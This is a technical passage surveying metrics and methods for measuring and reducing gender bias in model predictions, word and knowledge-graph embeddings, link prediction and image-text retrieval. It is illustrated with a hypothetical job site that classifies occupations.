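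Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, instead ask how well one label predicts another. For the attribute-to-task direction, they train a small model, called an attacker, to guess a person's true class from their gender. They train another to guess the class that the main model predicted. If Ψ_D is the first attacker's accuracy or a similar score, and Ψ_M is the second's, then

DPA = (Ψ_M − Ψ_D) / (Ψ_M + Ψ_D).

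In the nursing example, the best guess is nurse for every woman and physician for every man. This guess matches 70% of the true labels and 82.5% of the predictions, so DPA is 0.125/1.525, or about 0.08. But only the predictions contain mistakes, which makes the comparison unfair. Tokas and colleagues therefore randomly change enough true labels to match the main model's accuracy. If the model made only the 25 mistakes needed to produce the table, it was 87.5% accurate. Changing 12.5% of the true labels lowers the first attacker's accuracy to about 65% and raises DPA to about 0.12.

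Tokas and colleagues tested DPA on a balanced set of 6,156 COCO pictures, with equal numbers of men and women for each object. As they covered more of the people, a network relied more on the background, including unlabelled objects such as ski poles, to predict gender. Task-to-attribute DPA rose from 0.023 to 0.104, while the directional metric stayed at zero. They also ranked nine networks by how strongly gender influenced the activities the networks predicted in imSitu. DPA gave the same ranking on balanced data and swapped only two neighbouring networks on unbalanced data.

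DPA is less suitable for hiring. Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the company hires 50 of the men and 25 of the women. The data are unbiased under the directional metric because both groups have a 25% chance of being hired, but biased under DPA because the four counts are unequal. Tokas and colleagues recommend the directional metric in such cases. DPA also gives only one figure for all the classes, so an auditor can't use it to identify nurses as the problem without running it separately on small parts of the tree.

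DPA also depends on how the attacker's guesses are scored. Suppose a model labels 95% of both the women and the men in the nursing example as physicians. Gender no longer affects the prediction, and the directional metric is −0.20. But an attacker can now reach 95% accuracy by always guessing physician, so DPA based on accuracy would wrongly indicate amplification. A score that gives nurses and physicians equal weight would avoid this mistake, which is more likely at levels with many rare classes.

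### Text and changing data

Researchers still use the directional metric. *From Global to Local* (2025), for example, applied it to a model that answers questions about pictures. But newer metrics cover cases where counting labels isn't enough.

Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025), in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, measure amplification in picture captions. Labels can't distinguish "He has a ball" from "He does not have a ball", since both mention a man and a ball. In one experiment, they chose human-written captions with equal numbers of men and women for each object, but with verbs that differed by gender. For example, captions about beds more often described men as lying and women as sitting. As they increased this imbalance from 30–20 to 45–5, the label-based measures of bias stayed at 0.50, meaning no bias. Their own measure, which uses the whole caption with the gendered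 words removed, rose from 0.64 to 0.89. A job site would need such a metric if its model wrote descriptions of candidates.

Dwivedi and colleagues address differences between the training and test data. Suppose the gap between men and women is 30 points in the training data, 10 points in the test data and 20 points in the predictions. The model has reduced the gap by 10 points compared with the training data but increased it by 10 points compared with the test data. Their metric, Scaled Bias Amplification, uses only the test data as its baseline. It therefore measures how the model's mistakes affect the current population, but it doesn't measure amplification of the bias in the training data unless the two sets are similar.

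It also ignores the sign of each change and gives more weight to rarer labels. A label with 4 test examples has ten times the weight of one with 400, so chance errors in small classes can have a large effect. An auditor with a small test set would do better to report the signed changes against both baselines and leave out classes with too few people.

### A procedure for comparing two models

The auditor starts by training a matched pair of models, one flat and one hierarchical. Both should predict specific occupations, each of which implies a parent category. If the hierarchical model also predicts parent categories separately, the auditor should score those predictions too, because they may differ from the parents implied by the predicted occupations.

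The test set must contain enough people from each group in each class. *BRIDGE the Gap* examined whether a model gave English-language learners too few top marks in a science test. On a typical question with about 200 answers from learners, a standard split would leave three or fewer top-scoring learners in the test set. The researchers therefore chose five questions with about 200,000 answers each and trained on a small sample, which kept between 713 and 3,658 top-scoring learners per question available for the study. Similarly, a job site may have to report some rare occupations only as part of their parent category.

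The auditor then needs to choose thresholds, because a threshold can turn a small gap into a large one. In *Mind the Gap*, Plecko and Bareinboim (2024) give the example of a company that has hired 49% of its female applicants and 51% of its male applicants. If a model predicts hiring from gender alone, applying a 50% threshold to its scores widens the gap from 2 points to 100. Comparing men and women on their average scores as well as their final labels shows how much of the amplification comes from the threshold.

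Wang and Russakovsky recommend choosing a threshold that makes the total number of positive predictions match the number of positive labels in the data. For example, if 40% of health professionals in the training data are nurses, the auditor finds the score that separates the top 40% of profiles in a validation set and uses it as the threshold for the test set. The auditor should apply the same rule to both models. Wang and Russakovsky found that choosing the threshold this way removed almost all the amplification the 2017 metric had measured in COCO.

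Matching the predicted totals to the actual totals doesn't always reduce amplification. In the nursing example, the model predicts 85 nurses when there are 80. Relabeling five of the predicted female nurses as physicians lowers amplification from 0.125 to 0.10, but relabeling five of the predicted male nurses instead raises it to 0.15.

Next, the auditor trains both models several times with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Wang and Russakovsky found that amplification varied much more between runs than accuracy. When they trained three types of network five times each on celebrity photographs, the networks ranked consistently by accuracy, but their amplification ranges overlapped too much to rank them. Of the 48 recent fairness papers they surveyed, 25 reported a fairness result without error bars.

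There is no standard number of runs. *BRIDGE the Gap* used 10, Hall and colleagues used 20 and Subramonian and colleagues used 25. In *BRIDGE the Gap*, average amplification on one of the science questions was 0.0097 with a standard deviation of 0.0081, so a single run could easily have shown almost none. Averaged over the 10 runs, amplification was statistically significant for all five questions.

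If the flat and hierarchical models share a seed in each run, the auditor can compare them run by run. Here are some possible results for the job site.

| Run | Flat model | Hierarchical model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Average | 0.110 | 0.128 | 0.018 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.090 to 0.130 | 0.118 to 0.138 | 0.008 to 0.028 |

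The intervals for the two models overlap, but the interval for the difference does not include zero. In this example, the hierarchy adds about 0.018 to the amplification.

The auditor can use bootstrapping to estimate the uncertainty from having a limited number of test subjects, which repeated training does not cover. Bootstrapping repeatedly draws people at random from the test set, with replacement, and recalculates the metric each time. In the nursing example, if all the model's mistakes go in the direction shown, the 95% interval around 0.125 runs from about 0.08 to 0.17. With only 10 women and 10 men, the same error rates would give an interval that includes zero.

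The final report should give the amplification and its interval for both models at every level and under every large parent, along with the difference between the models. It should also give each group's true-positive and false-positive rates, since a model's error rates can differ widely between groups even when it doesn't amplify bias.

### The data as the reference point

All of these metrics compare a model's predictions with the recorded labels, so a model that reproduces the labels perfectly scores zero even if the labels are unfair or wrong. Suppose 10 of the 60 women whom the job site recorded as nurses are actually physicians. A model that repeats this mistake scores zero, while one that correctly identifies all 10 as physicians scores −0.05, as if it had erred in women's favour. Measured against the corrected labels, the first model scores 0.05 and the second scores zero.

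Wang and Russakovsky therefore recommend these metrics mainly for tasks with reliable labels, such as detecting automated accounts on social media, where there might be bias against names from certain regions. Occupations are less clear-cut, so before relying on the results, the site could ask people who know the occupations to relabel a sample of profiles, with names and pronouns hidden, and calculate amplification against both sets of labels. If staff have more trouble telling nurses from carers than health care from engineering, the two sets will differ most at the lowest level of the tree.

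## Measuring and reducing bias in the embedding itself

The job site may use its embeddings for more than predicting occupations, such as suggesting contacts or filling gaps in a profile. An auditor can then look for bias in the embedding's distances and directions as well as in the predicted labels. Researchers developed the standard tests for this on words, and one study used them to compare embeddings in ordinary and hyperbolic space.

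### Word vectors in ordinary and hyperbolic space

A word vector is an embedding of a word, learned from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. GloVe is a widely used method for producing word vectors, and Tifrea and colleagues adapted it to hyperbolic space in 2018. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Bias in Hyperbolic Word Embeddings* (2021), Kumar, Bhotia and colleagues tested both versions for gender bias, using 100-dimensional vectors trained on the same 1.4 billion words of English Wikipedia.

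They used the word embedding association test, which compares sets of words. One test has eight career words, such as "salary" and "office", and eight family words, such as "home" and "wedding". It also has eight male words, such as "he" and "uncle", and eight female words, such as "she" and "aunt". For each career or family word w, we calculate

s(w) = average similarity to the male words − average similarity to the female words.

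The effect size is then

d = (average s of the career words − average s of the family words) / standard deviation of s over all 16 words.

A positive d means that career words lean towards the male words more than family words do. If the two averages are 0.04 and −0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.08, d is 0.75. The largest possible value is about 2. To get a p-value, we divide the same 16 words into two sets of eight in other ways and count how often the difference is at least as large as the real one.

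| Test | Ordinary space | Hyperbolic space |
|---|---|---|
| Career and family | 0.74 (p = 0.077) | 0.89 (p = 0.042) |
| Maths and art | 0.17 (p = 0.419) | 0.29 (p = 0.305) |
| Science and art | −0.11 (p = 0.544) | 0.46 (p = 0.214) |

The effect sizes were larger in hyperbolic space on all three tests, but a test of analogies gave the opposite result. Each question in that test has four pairs of words: one that differs in gender by definition (wizard and witch), one stereotyped pair (doctor and nurse) and two unrelated pairs (such as salt and pepper). The test records which pair best matches the relation between "he" and "she" in the embedding.

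| Best match | Ordinary space | Hyperbolic space |
|---|---|---|
| Pair that differs by definition | 79.5% | 75.3% |
| Stereotyped pair | 14.8% | 7.0% |
| Unrelated pair | 5.7% | 17.7% |

Kumar and colleagues do not treat the lower share of stereotyped pairs as an advantage of hyperbolic space, because the hyperbolic vectors also did worse on the other pairs. This weaker performance explains only part of the difference. Without the unrelated answers, stereotyped pairs are still 15.7% of the remaining answers in ordinary space and 8.5% in hyperbolic space. Tuning may explain some of the rest. An analogy has two possible answers in hyperbolic space, and a setting determines where between them to look. The researchers chose the value that worked best on the pairs that differ by definition, whereas ordinary vectors have no such setting.

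The evidence from the association tests is also weak. Only one of the six p-values is below the usual threshold of 0.05, and it would not be significant after correcting for three tests. Each p-value concerns a single embedding, so none tests whether the two embeddings differ. With eight words in each set, an effect size has a standard error of roughly 0.5. The standard error of the difference between embeddings is probably smaller, since both were tested on the same words, but gaps of 0.15 and 0.12 are still unconvincing. The gap of 0.57 for science and art is more striking, although that test shares its eight art words with the maths test. The study also compared only one trained copy of each embedding.

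The choice of similarity measure does not seem to explain the larger effects. In ordinary space, the researchers used cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. In hyperbolic space they used distance, which also depends on how far each word is from the centre. When they repeated the hyperbolic tests with cosine similarity, the effect sizes rose to 0.94, 0.42 and 0.53.

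Kumar and colleagues suggest that the curvature of hyperbolic space could be the cause, but leave the question for future work. The hyperbolic vectors may instead have captured more of what was in the text, including stereotypes, since they also agreed better with people's ratings of word similarity. Choosing between these explanations would require measuring how strongly Wikipedia links career words with men. Without that measurement, we also can't tell whether either embedding amplifies the bias in its data.

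The study also does not measure the bias added by a hierarchy as defined here, because neither version of GloVe was trained on a tree. Any hierarchy was implicit in the text, for example where "nurse" and "carer" appear in similar sentences. The comparison therefore resembles one between two flat models, one ordinary and one hyperbolic.

### Removing gender from word vectors

The association test scores sets of words. To score one word at a time, Kumar and colleagues introduced gyrocosine bias. They find the average position of the male words and the average position of the female words, then draw an arrow from one to the other. The score depends on the angle between this arrow and the word's direction from the centre of the space. In hyperbolic space, the arrow from male to female is not the exact reverse of the arrow from female to male, so the formula uses both:

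γ(w) = [cos(w, male to female) − cos(w, female to male)] / 2.

If the two cosines for "nurse" are 0.30 and −0.26, its score is 0.28, and a positive score means the word leans female. Across a list of professions, these scores correlated at 0.952 with a similar measure in ordinary GloVe. Largely the same jobs therefore lean female in both embeddings, but the correlation can't show which embedding is more biased, because doubling every score would leave it unchanged.

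The researchers then moved each gender-neutral word to reduce its score while keeping its direction close to the original. For each word they minimized

½ × |γ(new)| + ½ × [1 − cos(new, old)] / 2.

They did this for 126,065 words and left words such as "mother" alone. The share of stereotyped answers to the analogy questions fell from 7.0% to zero, and the share of pairs that differ by definition rose from 75.3% to 83.0%. Agreement with human similarity ratings barely changed.

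Results on the association tests were less consistent. The effect size fell from 0.89 to 0.31 for career and family and from 0.46 to −0.20 for science and art. For maths and art it went from 0.29 to −0.54, further from zero than before, and maths words now lean female relative to art words. The paper treats any p-value above 0.5 as insignificant bias, and this result has a p-value of 0.83. But the test is one-sided, so a high p-value can mean that the association has reversed.

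A broader objection is that debiasing can hide bias without removing it. *The Lifecycle of "Facts"* (Kraft and Usbeck, 2022), a survey of bias in knowledge graphs, cites this criticism from Gonen and Goldberg, who made it about an earlier method for ordinary word vectors. That method reduces bias by its own measure, but other signs of the bias can remain. For example, "nurse" may no longer be closer to "she" than to "he" but still be near "receptionist" and "hairdresser", so a program that uses the vectors could still group these jobs together.

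The objection probably applies to the hyperbolic method too. Its formula penalises a lean along one gender axis but also discourages changes in direction, which tends to keep old neighbours together. A more demanding test would be to train a classifier to predict each word's original lean from its new vector. Kumar and colleagues did not run this test, so their results show that bias fell on particular measures, but not how much gender information remains.

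### Measuring bias in knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph resembles the job site's data more closely than word vectors do, because it contains facts about people. It stores each fact as a triple, such as (Marie Curie, has occupation, physicist). It can also record that a physicist is a kind of scientist, so it can contain a label tree. Real graphs are missing many facts, and link prediction uses embeddings to fill them in. In TransE, a simple and popular method, the person's embedding plus the relation's embedding should be close to the answer's embedding.

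Fisher, Palfrey and colleagues (2019) explain in *Measuring social bias in knowledge graph embeddings* that this addition makes the word association test unsuitable. Suppose a person is at 1 on a line, "nurse" is at 2 and "doctor" is at 5. The person is closer to "nurse", but if the relation "has occupation" adds 4, the prediction lands on "doctor".

Comparing the predictions for one man and one woman does not work well either. When Fisher and colleagues compared Barack and Michelle Obama, "military commander" was among the 20 most female occupations, although the data contained 1,077 male commanders and no female ones. They therefore shift every person's embedding slightly towards "male" and away from "female", then measure the average change in the score for each occupation. This raised the scores for occupations such as banker and engineer, while the opposite shift raised the scores for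 nurse and homekeeper. The bias did not simply follow the share of men in each occupation. Banker had a stronger male bias than priest, although 96% of the bankers in the data were men compared with 99% of the priests.

These scores have no natural scale, so an auditor can't subtract the bias in the data from them. Comparing different embeddings is also risky, because the ranking can depend on the measure. *Towards Automatic Bias Detection in Knowledge Graphs* (2021) applied the shifting method to four embeddings of one graph, and TransE had the highest gender score, 1.566 against 0.208 or less for the others. But TransE had the lowest score on a measure based on demographic parity, 0.127 against 0.177 or more.

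A more direct approach is to hide some known facts and check how often the model recovers them for each group. Das and Soni (2025), in *Social Biases in Knowledge Representations of Wikidata*, did this for people from 21 countries and regions. For each occupation, they hid the occupation link for half of the people and trained four kinds of embedding on the remaining data. A classifier then used the embeddings to predict whether a person had the occupation. The table averages the results over all occupations and places.

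| Embedding | Accuracy | True-positive rate (men, women) | False-positive rate (men, women) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 86.5% | 90%, 86% | 15%, 16% |
| DistMult | 82.7% | 84%, 83% | 17%, 20% |
| CompGCN | 81.6% | 85%, 85% | 13%, 13% |
| GeKC | 93.0% | 90%, 81% | 7%, 7% |

GeKC, the newest of the four, was the most accurate and had the largest gap in true-positive rates. Some individual occupations had larger gaps than the average. In France, Germany and Spain, the classifier favoured men for engineer and economist and women for volleyball player. In this study, favouring men usually means recognising a larger share of the men who have the job, so the classifier can favour men in an occupation even if most people in it are women.

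Das and Soni then counted the occupations that favoured men, women or neither in each place and grouped places with similar counts. They report that the groups broadly match the divide between richer countries (the Global North) and poorer ones (the Global South). The match is loose, since Spain and New Zealand are in the same group as India and Nigeria in the GeKC results. The grouping may also partly reflect how much data Wikidata has on each place, because larger collections contain more occupations to count. Some occupations also contain very few people, because the study included any with at least two men and two women, and error rates based on so few people are unreliable.

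### Whether graph embeddings exceed the bias in their data

The gaps in the 2025 study are unequal error rates, not amplification. Bourli (2021), in *Bias in Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, looked for amplification by comparing predictions with the facts in the graph. She used Wikidata entries for about 1.7 million men and 336,000 women. She took the five occupations most strongly linked with each gender and asked the model for the people most likely to hold them. She then counted the men or women among those people and subtracted the number expected from the data. The table gives the average difference in percentage points, counting men for the male-linked occupations and women for the female-linked ones. TransH is a variant of TransE that works better when many people share the same answer.

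| Embedding | Group | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | Men | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| TransE | Women | 16.0 | 7.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| TransH | Men | −6.0 | −2.0 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| TransH | Women | 8.0 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 0.6 |

Most of the differences are positive, which indicates amplification. But five lists of 10 contain only 50 people, so a difference of 16 points is eight people and a difference of 2 points is one person. In the top 100, three of the four differences are below 1 point. In a second graph, some occupations could not show amplification because the expected share of African American people in them was already 100%.

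Radstok, Chekol and Schäfer (2021), in *Are knowledge graph embedding models biased*, reached the opposite conclusion from a similar comparison. They examined the top 100 predictions for the five most common occupations in each of two graphs. For most occupations, women's share was slightly higher in the predictions than in the data, so Radstok and colleagues describe the model as less biased than its data. For example, women were 13.4% of the politicians in a subset of Wikidata and 20% of those predicted by TransE. Actors were among the exceptions, because TransE strengthened an existing link by raising women's share from 57.1% to 61.6%.

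They also added women to the data until the common occupations were more balanced, and many of the gaps grew. After balancing, women were 49.5% of the footballers in the data but 91.9% of those TransE predicted. DistMult, another embedding method, predicted 50%. A developer who balances the data therefore still has to check the predictions.

The two studies covered different occupations and mostly different depths in the ranking, so both can be right. Together they show that a graph embedding can be more biased than its data, particularly at the top of a list, but not that it usually is. Kraft and Usbeck give a more one-sided picture in their survey. They credit only an earlier paper by Bourli and Pitoura with comparing a model's bias with the frequencies in the graph, although they describe Radstok and colleagues' comparison elsewhere in the survey.

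Other studies also suggest that findings from one graph or model may not hold for others. *Diversity matters* (2023) found that the ranking of biased occupations in Wikidata changed sharply with the choice of people and embedding method. *Understanding Gender Bias in Knowledge Base Embeddings* (Du, Zheng and colleagues) traced bias to individual facts, which a developer can then inspect. *Model-Agnostic Bias Measurement in Link Prediction* (Schwertmann, Kannan Ravi and de Melo) found that gender bias in predicted occupations tended to be higher when a model combined the graph with a language model.

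None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the hierarchy. Doing so would require training the same embedding with and without the links between occupations and their parent classes.

### Training an embedding to lose a protected attribute

Deleting gender from a knowledge graph works no better than deleting it from the job site's profiles. *Adversarial Learning for Debiasing Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Arduini, Noci and colleagues, 2020) found that a classifier could still predict gender from embeddings trained without the gender links.

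Adversarial training is meant to remove gender information from embeddings using two networks. A filter network changes the embeddings, and an adversary network learns to predict gender from the changed embeddings. Training rewards the filter for making the adversary's predictions fail, but a filter that gave everyone the same embedding would also achieve that, so the loss needs a second term to preserve useful information.

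Arduini and colleagues penalise the squared distance between the old and new embeddings. Their method needs only the finished embeddings and people's genders, so a developer can apply it without retraining the original model. On data about Americans in 44 occupations, it reduced accuracy at predicting gender from 67% or 68% to between 44% and 54%. Guessing would give about 50%. Accuracy at predicting occupation started at 49% for TransH and stayed at 48% or 49%. For TransD, a related method, it fell from 49% to between 41% and 44%. The study did not test whether errors in the predicted occupations became more equal between men and women.

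Bose and Hamilton (2019), in *Compositional Fairness Constraints for Graph Embeddings*, designed a more flexible version that lets each user choose which attributes a system should ignore. They train a separate filter f for each attribute. If S is the set of attributes that a user wants to hide, the new embedding is the average of the filtered ones:

new embedding = (1/|S|) Σ f_k(old embedding), for each attribute k in S.

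During training, the method picks a random set of attributes at each step, so that the filters learn to work in combination. The loss is

link-prediction loss + λ × (log-probability that the adversaries assign to the true attributes).

A larger λ removes more information but usually lowers accuracy. If an embedding contained no information about gender, any prediction based only on it would be independent of gender and so would satisfy demographic parity.

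Bose and Hamilton tested the method on a million film ratings, treating users' gender, age and occupation as protected. They used AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking, to measure how well a new classifier could predict gender. Filtering out all three attributes reduced the AUC from 0.71 to 0.51, slightly lower than the 0.53 achieved by a model trained to hide only gender. The average difference between the ratings predicted for men and women also fell sharply, but the typical error in a predicted rating rose about 17%, from 0.865 to 1.01.

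On Freebase, a general knowledge graph, the method removed less information and harmed predictions more. The protected attributes were stand-ins, such as whether someone had been nominated for an award. The AUC fell only from 0.97–0.99 to 0.77–0.81, while the average rank of the correct answer worsened from 285 to 542. Bose and Hamilton suggest that these attributes were closely related to the facts the model had to predict. The job site could have the same problem, because gender is related to many details of people's careers.

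Success against one adversary also does not prove that the information has gone, because, as Radstok and colleagues point out, a more powerful model might still detect it. This is similar to the objection to debiased word vectors. In Bose and Hamilton's experiments, the new classifier had the same capacity as the adversary, so an auditor should also try larger and different classifiers.

Even complete removal may be the wrong goal for the job site, because demographic parity rules out a perfect classifier when base rates differ. Adversarial training makes more sense for features that should not depend on gender, such as the order of the site's general career advice.

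### Fairness at different distances in a graph

The site might also use its embeddings to suggest professional contacts. Researchers often call such a system fair if it predicts links within groups and between groups at the same average rate. Marey, Viard and Laclau (2026) object in *k-hop Fairness* that a system can pass this test by suggesting links between groups in parts of the network where they already mix, without helping people in segregated parts.

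Their alternative measures fairness separately at each distance. Two people are k hops apart if the shortest chain between them has k links. For each person, we take everyone exactly k hops away, add up the predicted probabilities of a link to those in a given group, and divide by the number of people at that distance. We then average the results within each group, and the k-hop gap is the largest difference between groups.

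Suppose every man has ten people two hops away, six of them men, and every woman has ten, two of them men. The model gives each possible link a probability of 50%. Links within and between groups then have the same average probability, so the model is fair by the usual measure. But a man's exposure to men is 6 × 0.5 / 10 = 0.30 and a woman's is 2 × 0.5 / 10 = 0.10, so the two-hop gap is 0.20. If most senior staff are men, the women are less likely to receive a useful introduction.

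Marey and colleagues tested several models on social, blog, citation and artificial networks. In most cases, the models were least fair at the distances where the original network was most segregated. Adding links to reduce segregation at one distance could increase it at another. In a network of political blogs, reducing it at two hops also reduced it at one hop but increased it at three.

They also adjusted the predicted probabilities after training, changing only those for pairs exactly k hops apart and penalising large changes. This consistently reduced the targeted gap without affecting the gaps at other distances. Accuracy did not fall at one hop, but only because those pairs were already linked in the training data, so the accuracy test excluded them. The loss of accuracy could be substantial at two hops and was small at longer distances. The method also requires computing the distance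 between every pair of people, which is impractical for a very large network.

These experiments did not use knowledge graphs or label trees, and the measure cannot be applied directly to links between people and occupations, because it needs people with a known group at both ends and occupations have no gender. But a developer could adapt the idea to the job site's tree. Among people recorded as nurses, an auditor could compare the average scores the model gives men and women for occupations two steps away, such as carer, and four steps away, such as physician. If women score higher for carer and men score higher for physician, the embedding links gender with the direction in which it places people relative to their recorded job, even if the model labels them all nurses.

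## Measuring and reducing bias in retrieval

An employer who searches the job site sees only a short list of profiles, not predicted labels or distances. The list usually comes from nearest-neighbour retrieval, which compares the query's embedding with every profile's and returns the K most similar profiles. If the list holds ten profiles, the employer doesn't see the eleventh, however small the difference in similarity. Image search works the same way when a model embeds pictures and text in one shared space, and most research on bias in retrieval uses pictures.

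### How a small tilt skews the top ten

Suppose ten men and ten women on the site match the query "engineer" equally well. In both groups, the similarity scores run from 0.320 down to 0.302 in steps of 0.002, so the top ten contains five men and five women. Now suppose the embedding places "engineer" slightly closer to profiles that seem to belong to men, and every woman's score falls by 0.011.

| Group | Highest scores | Places in the top ten |
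|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.320, 0.318, 0.316, 0.314, 0.312, 0.310, 0.308, 0.306 | 5 before the tilt, 8 after |
| Women before the tilt | 0.320, 0.318, 0.316, 0.314, 0.312 | 5 |
| Women after the tilt | 0.309, 0.307, 0.305 | 2 |

The women's average score has fallen by less than 4%, but they have lost three of their five places on the page. The third-ranked woman falls short of a place by 0.001.

The effect of a gap in average scores between groups depends on its size relative to the spread of the scores, and it is strongest at the top of the list. Suppose the scores of 1,000 men and 1,000 women follow bell curves of the same width, and the women's average is half a standard deviation lower. Men then make up 60% of the top 1,000 results but about 81% of the top ten. An auditor should therefore measure each group's share of the results that users actually look at.

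### Searches that do not mention gender

Wang, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?*, measured this kind of skew in image search. When they searched for "a person is cooking", only two of the top ten pictures showed women. For a query c, they count the pictures in the top K that show only men and those that show only women, then calculate

Δ_K(c) = (N_male − N_female) / (N_male + N_female).

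Pictures that show both men and women, or neither, don't count, and Δ is zero if no other pictures remain. For example, eight pictures of men and two of women give a Δ of 0.6. The study's main measure, Bias@K, is the average of Δ over all queries, so it ranges from −1 (only women) to 1 (only men).

The queries were captions from COCO and from Flickr30K, a similar set of photographs. Wang and colleagues removed the gender from each caption, so that "a little girl" became "a little child", and used the original captions to label the pictures by gender. They tested SCAN, which they trained on each dataset's own pictures and captions, and CLIP, a general-purpose model OpenAI had trained on pictures and text from the internet. SCAN's Bias@10 on Flickr30K was 0.396, meaning about 70% of the gendered pictures showed men. CLIP's was 0.265 on a COCO test with 1,000 pictures, or about 63% men.

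These figures do not establish amplification, because Bias@K ignores the gender balance of the collection. Each caption describes a particular picture, so if most captions describe pictures of men, even a perfect system will return mostly men in first place. Men made up about 71% of the COCO pictures that Wang and Russakovsky examined, a larger share than in CLIP's results here. The two studies chose and labelled their pictures differently, so the comparison is only rough. Bias@K can also miss stereotypes, since a system that returns only men for "mechanic" and only women for "nurse" averages zero across the two queries. An auditor should also look at Δ for each query.

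The researchers' remedy for SCAN, balanced sampling, changes its training. SCAN learns by comparing a caption's similarity S to the right picture with its similarity to a wrong one:

loss = max(0, γ − S(caption, right picture) + S(caption, wrong picture)).

The loss reaches zero once the right picture scores higher than the wrong one by at least the margin γ. Because the training data contain more men than women, most of the wrong pictures show men. For captions that don't mention gender, balanced sampling instead picks wrong pictures of men and of women equally often. Training with only the balanced loss lowered Recall@10, the share of queries for which the right picture is in the top ten, by 10.9% on Flickr30K, so the researchers gave it a weight of 0.4 and the ordinary loss 0.6.

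For CLIP, they used feature clipping, which needs no retraining. They estimated how much information about gender each of the roughly 500 numbers in an embedding contains, then deleted the 100 with the most from both the image and text embeddings.

| Test set | Model | Bias@10 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, 1,000 pictures | SCAN | 0.251 | 91.0% |
| | SCAN with balanced sampling | 0.235 | 90.9% |
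| | CLIP | 0.265 | 88.0% |
| | CLIP with clipping | 0.206 | 86.0% |
| COCO, 5,000 pictures | SCAN | 0.248 | 67.8% |
| | SCAN with balanced sampling | 0.229 | 68.5% |
| | CLIP | 0.213 | 64.7% |
| | CLIP with clipping | 0.161 | 62.0% |
| Flickr30K | SCAN | 0.396 | 79.1% |
| | SCAN with balanced sampling | 0.354 | 77.7% |
| | CLIP | 0.359 | 93.6% |
| | CLIP with clipping | 0.295 | 91.3% |

Clipping reduced bias by 18% to 24% and lowered recall by two or three points. Balanced sampling reduced bias by 6% to 11%. It barely lowered accuracy on COCO, but on Flickr30K the share of queries with the right picture in first place fell from 41.4% to 35.8%. Neither method came close to producing equal shares. Stronger clipping, which deleted 400 numbers instead of 100, lowered Recall@10 on the smaller COCO test from 86.0% to 34.2%.

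Wang and colleagues also measured the tilt directly, using pictures Google returned for 100 occupations. For each occupation, they compared the average similarity between its name and the pictures of men with the average for the pictures of women. The mean absolute difference in CLIP was 0.0111, about the same as in the job site example, though its effect on a ranking would depend on the spread of the scores. Clipping reduced the mean to 0.0064, but the difference grew for "doctor" and "police officer".

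Later studies have reused the test. *VisoGender* (2023) applied Bias@K and related measures to pictures of people at work, and *MASS* (2025) repeated the neutral-caption searches on COCO with a new matching method.

### Newer models and remedies

Newer and larger models are not reliably less biased. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public image-text models with between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters. They tested classification rather than retrieval, but both rely on the same similarities between images and text. One task was to tell blond hair from other hair in celebrity photographs, where models tend to do worst on blond men. When only model size changed, larger versions were on average 2.6 points more accurate on ImageNet but slightly less accurate on the worst-served group, for which accuracy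 fell in 16 of 26 comparisons.

The training data mattered more. In another task, models had to recognise types of car in misleading surroundings. Models trained on a carefully filtered dataset averaged 78.7% on the worst-served group, compared with 54.1% for those trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025) found that extending CLIP to more languages made retrieval more accurate but strengthened gender stereotypes, even in English. A developer who upgrades to a more accurate model therefore has to measure its bias again.

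*Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) questions the idea behind clipping, that a few of an embedding's numbers hold most of the information about gender. It examines SFID, a newer method that replaces the 100 most predictive numbers with neutral values instead of deleting them. A simple classifier could predict gender from CLIP's embeddings of faces 94.7% of the time before the replacement and 94.0% afterward. The information was spread across many more than 100 numbers. Of the 100 numbers most predictive of gender, 37 were also among the 100 most predictive of race, so changing them can distort other information.

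Their alternative, SPD, works with directions, each of which can combine all the numbers in an embedding. It trains a linear classifier to predict gender, removes the direction the classifier used, and repeats this on what remains. It then gives every embedding the same neutral value along the removed directions. With five directions removed, accuracy at predicting gender fell to 67.7%, while accuracy for race and age hardly changed.

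Zhao and colleagues also tested retrieval with gender-neutral captions on Flickr30K. Their measure, Skew@100, compares each gender's share of the top 100 with its share of the whole dataset:

skew = the larger of |log(share in results / share in dataset)| for men and for women,

averaged over all queries. If half of the pictures showed women, a skew of 0.172 would mean about 42 women in the top 100, and a skew of 0.070 about 47. The table gives Skew@100 followed by the share of queries with the right picture in first place. ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 are two versions of CLIP's image network, and XVLM is another image-text model.

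| Remedy | CLIP (ResNet-50) | CLIP (ViT-B/32) | XVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.188, 57.2% | 0.172, 58.9% | 0.236, 80.8% |
| Feature clipping | 0.154, 56.8% | 0.092, 57.7% | 0.221, 76.0% |
| SFID | 0.141, 56.9% | 0.074, 58.5% | 0.203, 78.0% |
| SPD | 0.118, 57.0% | 0.070, 59.7% | 0.186, 79.1% |

SPD had the lowest skew each time, but the standard deviations over ten runs were between 0.06 and 0.14, so some of its leads could be due to chance, especially the difference between 0.074 and 0.070. SFID's result is more surprising because it more than halved the skew of one version of CLIP while leaving gender almost as easy to predict as before. As with debiased word vectors, a good score on one test does not mean that the information is gone, and the skew could return in searches about other subjects.

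Remedies may also fail on new pictures. *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (2026) adjusts CLIP while it is in use. It reduced a measure of age skew from 0.421 to 0.151 on the source dataset, but only from 0.657 to 0.641 on a different dataset. The job site would need to test any remedy on its own profiles.

### What searchers see and believe

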